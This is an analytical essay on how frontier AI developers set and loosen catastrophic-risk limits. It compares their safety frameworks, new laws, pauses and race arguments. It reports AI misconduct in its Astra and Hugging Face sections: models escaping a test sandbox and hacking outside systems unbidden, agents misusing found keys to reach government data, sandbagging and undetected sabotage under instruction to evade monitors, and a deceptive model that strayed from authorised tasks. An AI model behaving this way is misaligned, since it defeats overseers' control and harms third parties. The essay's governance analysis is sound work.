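None of the leading AI companies has published a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. Readers have to infer a company's risk tolerance from other documents, mainly its frontier safety framework, which explains which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

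### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". OpenAI (2025) reaffirmed these commitments before the next summit, in Paris.

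The commitments come close to the strong version of the principle, because they make no exception for a very useful model or for a company whose rivals are ahead. But the companies choose their own thresholds, and may base them on a model's abilities, estimates of risk or other factors. How much the commitments restrain a company therefore depends on its framework, since it could keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it.

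### Three frameworks compared

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The entries on Google DeepMind's approval process and on industry-wide security are based on a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

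| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Existential threats, or destabilised global systems | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | "Severe" harm, without a figure |
| Probability stated | None | None | None |
| Benefits | Regular reports explain whether they justify the risks | No separate test | Google's AI principles require them to outweigh foreseeable risks substantially |
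| Competitors | The strongest safeguards depend on what they do | Safeguards may drop if a rival's are weaker | Security works fully only if the whole industry adopts it |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, and OpenAI has specified only the severity. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It could set a likelihood by adopting HSE's limit for industrial sites, which allows an accident that kills 1,000 people or more at most once in 100,000 years. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that its models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Since version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) has described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability",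 but it leaves the acceptable level to be judged case by case. Two executives could agree with all of these policies and still tolerate very different risks.

The companies' capability thresholds also differ, even for the same danger. All of them worry that AI could speed up AI research until nobody can control it. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's highest threshold includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. A company that had tripled its pace of progress would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of this part of OpenAI's.

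Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators to count benefits when setting a risk limit, so that companies could not appeal to those benefits again afterwards. Anthropic sets no numerical limit beforehand. Instead, every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, by which time many of those models are already in public use. Publication exposes the argument to criticism, but a company judging risks it has already taken has an obvious reason to conclude that the benefits justify them. OpenAI has no step for weighing benefits. On paper, it requires the same standard of safety from a model that might cure cancer as from a trivial one, though the people who decide what is "sufficient" may well take the benefits into account.

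Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards better than the other developer's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its safeguards could still weaken as those of the least careful developer do. Other parts of the frameworks guard against rising baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses a world with only the AI of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon.

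OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisers, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision unless their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already imposing. In that event, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. No company's policy requires an outsider's permission, and each company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic revised its framework four times between April and July 2026.

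### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026, to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

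The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including hostile states and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises projects such as research into much stronger security, complete records of its AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

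Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. It mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

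Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate research, or if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control. In the second case, Anthropic must be at least as safe as those competitors. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in that case. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

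The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless, and others asked why any other company should bind itself if Anthropic would not. The older policy was less absolute than this criticism suggests, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the government to act. But the new policy makes dependence on competitors the general rule rather than an exception.

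The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the company had learned something or wanted fewer restrictions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the older threshold for automated research. A promise to stop is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one as keeping it was becoming harder. Its argument about careless rivals may still be correct, but if every developer reasons this way, they will all continue because each thinks the others might.

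### Twelve frameworks and sixty-five criteria

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve companies' frameworks against established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering the identification, analysis, treatment and governance of risk. It gives a quotation and a reason for every score, so companies can see exactly where they disagree.

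Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it followed the best practice found on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice from all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

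The imaginary company would score 54% overall. The four groups seem to count equally, since

(75 + 54 + 47 + 39) ÷ 4 ≈ 54.

Risk tolerance is among the areas where even the best practice is weakest. The researchers wanted each company to state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and tie it to measurable warning signs and safeguards. Every company scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. The researchers point out that a stated tolerance also lets others see when a company lowers its standards, which may be one reason companies are reluctant to state one.

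Discretion was common elsewhere too. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, and often didn't make clear who could veto a release. Most had no senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

These marks measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement. A third of the marks may be fair for a field a few years old, judged by a standard from industries with decades of experience with accidents. But the field's youth is a better excuse for weak risk analysis, which is hard to do for AI, than for not appointing an auditor. The assessment predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so the company's 34% is for a version that still contained the promise to stop.

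### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows how a capability threshold works in practice. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

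OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By the time it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating. In tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

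OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described a revision as future work. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements for Astra when Astra already existed, paused the work that did not meet them and continued the rest. This arguably complied with the rule, since a halt must last only until OpenAI has specified its safeguards. But outsiders had no earlier standard for checking whether the new safeguards were strong enough.

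OpenAI isolated Astra's training from the internet, encrypted copies of the model and monitored all its tool use. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

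None of these results gives the residual risk. If each attempt to trick Astra were independent, someone who made 20 of them would get past its refusals at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

OpenAI has further protections to catch such a person, including software that scans conversations and a stricter setting for suspicious accounts. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often those protections all fail at once, how many people are trying and how much damage a success would do.

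OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this reasoning is less revealing than the older model's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI had seen little sign that Astra would do this unprompted. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

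Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to delay the model, spend heavily on protection and accept a worse product for some customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new checks may interrupt legitimate work. But crossing the threshold did not make the risk unacceptable. British safety law makes a similar distinction. A site that stores 25 tonnes of chlorine must write a detailed safety report because of the quantity, and HSE considers separately whether the risk to the neighbours is tolerable. OpenAI's Critical threshold, like the 25 tonnes, triggers extra requirements. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on a separate test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it, which OpenAI applies to itself without a numerical limit.

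Before the April 2025 revision, OpenAI had a rule that sounded more like a limit. The company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). That rating applied after safeguards, so Astra might have passed under the old rule too if OpenAI had rated its remaining risk as medium, but OpenAI would at least have had to publish the rating.

### What the law requires

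Some of these policies are no longer entirely voluntary. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for new laws in the European Union, California and New York. The laws require developers to say how they judge risk but let them decide how much to accept.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under the Code, a company must define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It may proceed with a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these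 duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This partly restores what Anthropic gave up in February, because a signatory may not proceed with a model whose risk it has judged unacceptable. The company still picks the criteria, but it has to justify them to officials who can ask questions and impose fines.

The law has also led companies to cover more dangers. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. But every signatory to the Code must assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, and OpenAI includes it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

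California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than OpenAI's "thousands". The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* considers it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

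A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that wrote "we will stop if the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000" could face a fine, while one that wrote "we may consider stopping" would be hard to fine. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to state a numerical risk tolerance, or by setting the number themselves.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have set an actual limit on risk, with courts deciding what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version drops the ban, largely follows California's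 approach, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both state laws may face challenges, because President Trump has ordered federal lawyers to contest state regulation of AI.

### What Altman and Anthropic's prospectus say

Executives are sometimes clearer than their companies' policies about what they will accept. In October 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports that Altman would not give up those gains for a guarantee against hacks, scams and misuse. But he would not accept the gravest dangers, such as a serious loss of control.

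Altman's position resembles HSE's. For ordinary harms, he lets benefits count, as HSE does in its middle band. For a loss of control, he seems to hold the strong version of the principle. But a developer accepts some chance of a loss of control, rather than the loss itself, and Altman did not say how large a chance would be too much. If he meant that any chance is too much, OpenAI would have to stop building more powerful models, since no developer can reduce the chance to zero.

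OpenAI's framework is also less strict about loss of control than Altman's words suggest. It sets no High or Critical thresholds for the abilities most closely connected with that danger, such as resisting shutdown and undermining safeguards. OpenAI lists these abilities as subjects for further research because it does not think it understands them well enough to set thresholds. Its threshold for AI that improves itself covers part of the problem, but the company has defined its limits most precisely for misuse, some of which Altman is willing to accept.

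Companies that sell shares to the public also have to describe their risks to investors. In September, *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) considered what Anthropic and OpenAI might have to disclose now that fear of extinction had become mainstream. Anthropic's prospectus, filed that autumn, warns investors of existential risks from AI. This is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks those risks are, because lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect a company from later lawsuits. Still, Anthropic has told investors, in a document for which it is legally liable, about a danger that its customers and neighbours would share even if they owned no stock.

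In the amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic made a more specific admission, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a doubling of the usual pace. This kind of progress compounds, so doubling the pace much more than doubles the result. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year makes the effective computing power behind a model 9 times larger, a year at double the pace makes it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

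The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This statement is narrower than METR's estimate that the pace on well-specified tasks had already roughly doubled.

Under the policy before February, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. The current policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report on such models if Anthropic redacts important evidence from the public version. Anthropic must also delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its rivals at this level can show that their own models are safe. Otherwise it may continue if its leaders conclude that the benefits justify the risk.

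## What to do when the risk is over the limit

A developer whose risk is over the limit can stop, slow down, restrict who uses the system, add safeguards, or carry on and explain why. Stopping prevents new dangers, although someone could still steal an already trained model. Slowing down helps only if safety work catches up in the meantime. Restricting use, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, guards against dangerous customers but not against a model that escapes during testing. Safeguards may bring the risk under the limit, but the developer has to estimate the risk again to find out. Carrying on with an explanation leaves the risk unchanged, so the developer is in effect asking for a higher limit.

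In aviation, a regulator can make this choice for the company.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A false reading from a single sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the fleet flew 500 million hours over its life, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow half a crash, so the estimate was about 30 times the limit.

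A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day because the two accidents looked similar and nobody had yet explained why. European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA saw no basis for a grounding without evidence linking the crashes. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in the same way.

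The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Before flights resumed, Boeing had to show that MCAS now compared two sensors, would not push the nose down repeatedly, and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to move some wiring, train their pilots in simulators and test-fly each aircraft. European regulators did their own review and cleared the MAX two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until 2023.

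Boeing lost about $20 billion, but regulators did not relax their conditions on account of the aircraft's value. Stopping was easier than it would be for AI, because airlines had other aircraft and no rival could put the MAX into service instead. The case also shows the danger of relying on estimates alone, since the FAA had an alarming estimate in December but grounded the fleet only after a second crash. When the risk is human extinction, a regulator has to act before it happens.

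### If a careful developer stops

The main argument for continuing is that if a careful developer stops, it merely hands the lead to careless ones. This is a claim about total risk, so one can check it by comparing the total risk if that developer continues with the total risk if it stops.

Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first determines what happens to everyone. If only careless developers compete, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A careful developer would run a 5% risk if it got there first, and has a 40% chance of doing so. If it joins and nothing else changes, the total is

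0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%,

so joining lowers the risk by six percentage points. But another strong competitor may also make everyone hurry. If the careful developer's own risk rises to 10% as a result, and the others' to 30%, the total becomes

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%,

and humanity would have been safer if the careful developer had stayed out.

Whether joining the race does more good than harm depends on how much sooner it brings superintelligence. Suppose safety research cuts every developer's risk by a tenth of its current level each year. Joining then does more harm than good if it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 3.4 years. If the careful developer has only a 10% chance of being first, that threshold falls to about nine months. The argument for joining is therefore much stronger for a leader than for a company that is well behind.

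It also depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. If any developer's system could cause a catastrophe independently, a careful developer that joins one careless one raises the total from 20% to

1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%.

In that case a careful developer helps only by changing what the others do, for example by inventing safeguards that they copy.

In 2022 Anthropic held back its first Claude model, partly to avoid speeding up competition. Its models are now among the most capable in the world, so any pressure it puts on rivals is much greater. Nobody has measured that pressure, and developers are poor judges of it because each tends to see itself as the careful one. New companies started by critics of existing ones have added to the competition. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's left OpenAI partly over safety, and Elon Musk started xAI after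 criticising both Google and OpenAI.

The Manhattan Project shows how a race can go on after the reason for it is gone. Compton and Oppenheimer continued in 1942 because they feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned the attempt. Nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

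In the example, the chance of catastrophe is still 14% even where joining helps. A developer can use the argument to show that it is lowering the risk, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that accepts the argument should want a limit that binds every developer, because if all of them stopped, none would give another the lead.

### How national security loosens the limit

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race changes the risk limit itself. Because governments have not agreed how much AI risk is tolerable, companies and AI safety groups have set their own standards, which they justify partly by the need to beat an adversary. Khlaaf and West call one result "safety revisionism", the replacement of established engineering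 terms and tests with vaguer ones. The armed forces may then adopt AI models that could not meet the standards for other military systems. Khlaaf and West consider this self-defeating, since unreliable models would weaken the security that the race was meant to protect.

The Cold War offers some support for their view that a real arms race does not require loose limits. In 1968 the US Defense Department required the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or an aircraft crash. The United States accepted these limits while competing with the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads.

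Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with military uses and regard claims about existential risk as speculative, but their argument applies to those claims too. If a country raises its limit from 1% to 5% because a rival might go first, and the rival then does the same, both accept five times the risk and neither gains an advantage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models got out of a closed test and onto the open internet. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have material they could use to complete the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part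 II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The incident did little economic damage, but it mattered because the models got past controls that OpenAI was relying on to contain them. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their own models, but those models already had internet access, sometimes by mistake.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work, citing the incident and Astra's growing cyber abilities. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also decided that its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and that staff must halt the behaviour within another 30 minutes unless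 they can conclusively rule out malice. Halting is therefore the default, though a model could still act for up to an hour before anyone stopped it.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September the heads of both companies were considering a joint slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

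Amodei had changed his mind. In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He now gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents had worked together to try to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's framework would count that as severe harm, but Amodei did not say how likely he thought it was.

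His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles, so they would need government support.
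3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Outsiders at either company could expose a broken promise, but they have no power to stop the use of a model as the FAA can ground an aircraft.

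Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". An open letter that year asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

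He is probably right that safety research on models gains more from a pause now than it would have in 2023. But the 2023 letter also proposed that developers use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by independent experts, and they did not need dangerous models for that. His own first two steps are similar, and he now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. If companies had agreed on rules and auditors in 2023, they could have started the present slowdown with both in place.

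The plan also leaves out how much of a slowdown would be enough. If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, halving the current pace would only restore the earlier one, which many people already considered dangerous.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any private information. OpenAI promised to resume "only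 when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again.

According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI later gave a different reason for the September pause, saying that an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, a supposedly sealed environment. It also said that pausing put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Boeing had to satisfy several regulators with specific changes before the MAX could fly, whereas OpenAI chose when to stop and made its own confidence the condition for starting again.

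Three days after the pause, OpenAI confirmed it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned an October launch, and that the model could handle more complex work with less human help. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to a Reuters summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

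This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a commercially valuable product for safety reasons. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, met the same standard. Cancelling a release also removes only part of the danger. The Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI and involved a model the public could not use.

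### The lawsuit and the MisAnthropic Statement

Critics outside the companies wanted more than voluntary pauses. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

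Those laws allow a court to order a company to stop. Under one of the several tests of unfairness that California courts use, a judge weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. A court that used this test might have to decide whether the benefits of frontier AI justify the risk, and the statute sets no numerical limit. The plaintiffs must also have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a disaster that has not happened. They may be able to rely on what they have spent countering the practice, because the state's supreme court accepted that kind of loss in 2023.

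On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first, and calls the company "not a safe AI company". The signatories include Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, safety researchers, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement also said Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

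That last charge is largely fair, because the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy replaced a general promise to stop with much narrower ones. The broader charge depends on the race argument. Amodei had given Anthropic's case in September, when he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. If Anthropic's presence lowers the total risk, it can consistently warn about a danger while helping to create it, but if its presence mainly speeds up the race, the warning makes its conduct worse. The statement includes no estimate of either effect and does not specify what Anthropic would have to do to become safe.

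### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. That is close to the strong version of the principle, because no benefit would make up for losing control.

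They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of 1 in 2 has a perplexity of 2, so a lower score means a better model. In general, if p is the probability a model gives to each correct word,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has tracked general ability fairly well. But it measures capability, and two models with the same score can present very different risks. One may have more tools, more training as an agent, or many copies working together, as in the Hugging Face incident. A limit also gives companies a reason to make their models appear less capable than they are, and they could do this by choosing unfamiliar text for the test. An outside body would therefore have to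 choose the text and run the test on the same terms for everyone.

Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better basis for a limit than perplexity alone, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards against a loss of control. Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be.

The table compares the responses by what a regulator would need in order to enforce them.

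| Response | Level of risk named | Who checks | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two pauses | None | OpenAI | For monitoring, missing the 30-minute limits; for the pauses, nothing specified |
| Amodei's plan | None | Outside evaluators, without power to stop work | Breaking a safety commitment; no limit on pace yet |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None; the bar is unpublished | OpenAI | Falling short in its alignment tests |
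| Lawsuit | None in the law it relies on | A California court | A practice that the court finds unfair or unlawful |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | None | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's shared limits | None; limits on capability, still to be set | Nobody named | Passing a threshold without enough safeguards; no penalty named |

None of the six includes a probability of catastrophe, so even a company that followed all of them could not tell the public how much risk remained. The two plans for industry-wide action could still develop into real limits. Amodei's provides people to check compliance but doesn't give them a number to check against. OpenAI's has a unit of measurement but doesn't provide anyone to check compliance.

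### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has long objected to this line of thought. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers make a technology safe by working on it in the open. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he added that predictions of doom discourage the investment that would make AI safer. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies slowed down, but his argument has some merit, because better models often make fewer mistakes and researchers learn about failures by building systems and watching them. It works less well for the Hugging Face incident, where the models were dangerous partly because they were so good at pursuing their task.

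Slowing down could also waste an advantage in cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which new models can help people find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. If careful companies pause while criminals catch up using openly available models, defenders lose some of that time. This is a good reason to give capable models to defenders during a slowdown, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a weaker reason to train even more dangerous models.

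A complete halt in training could also make the next model a much larger jump than usual, because chip factories and data centres would keep growing during the pause. If available computing power doubled every year, it would quadruple over a two-year pause. Amodei's plan would reduce this problem, because training would continue in smaller steps with checks between them.

The US government objects to slowing down because of competition with China. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and intended to keep it that way. According to Condon, Trump also believes fears about AI are overblown. But a large lead over China makes it easier to slow down. A country with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and still be first, far longer than it could with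 a three-month lead. The objection is therefore strongest if the American lead is small, but Trump claims it is large.

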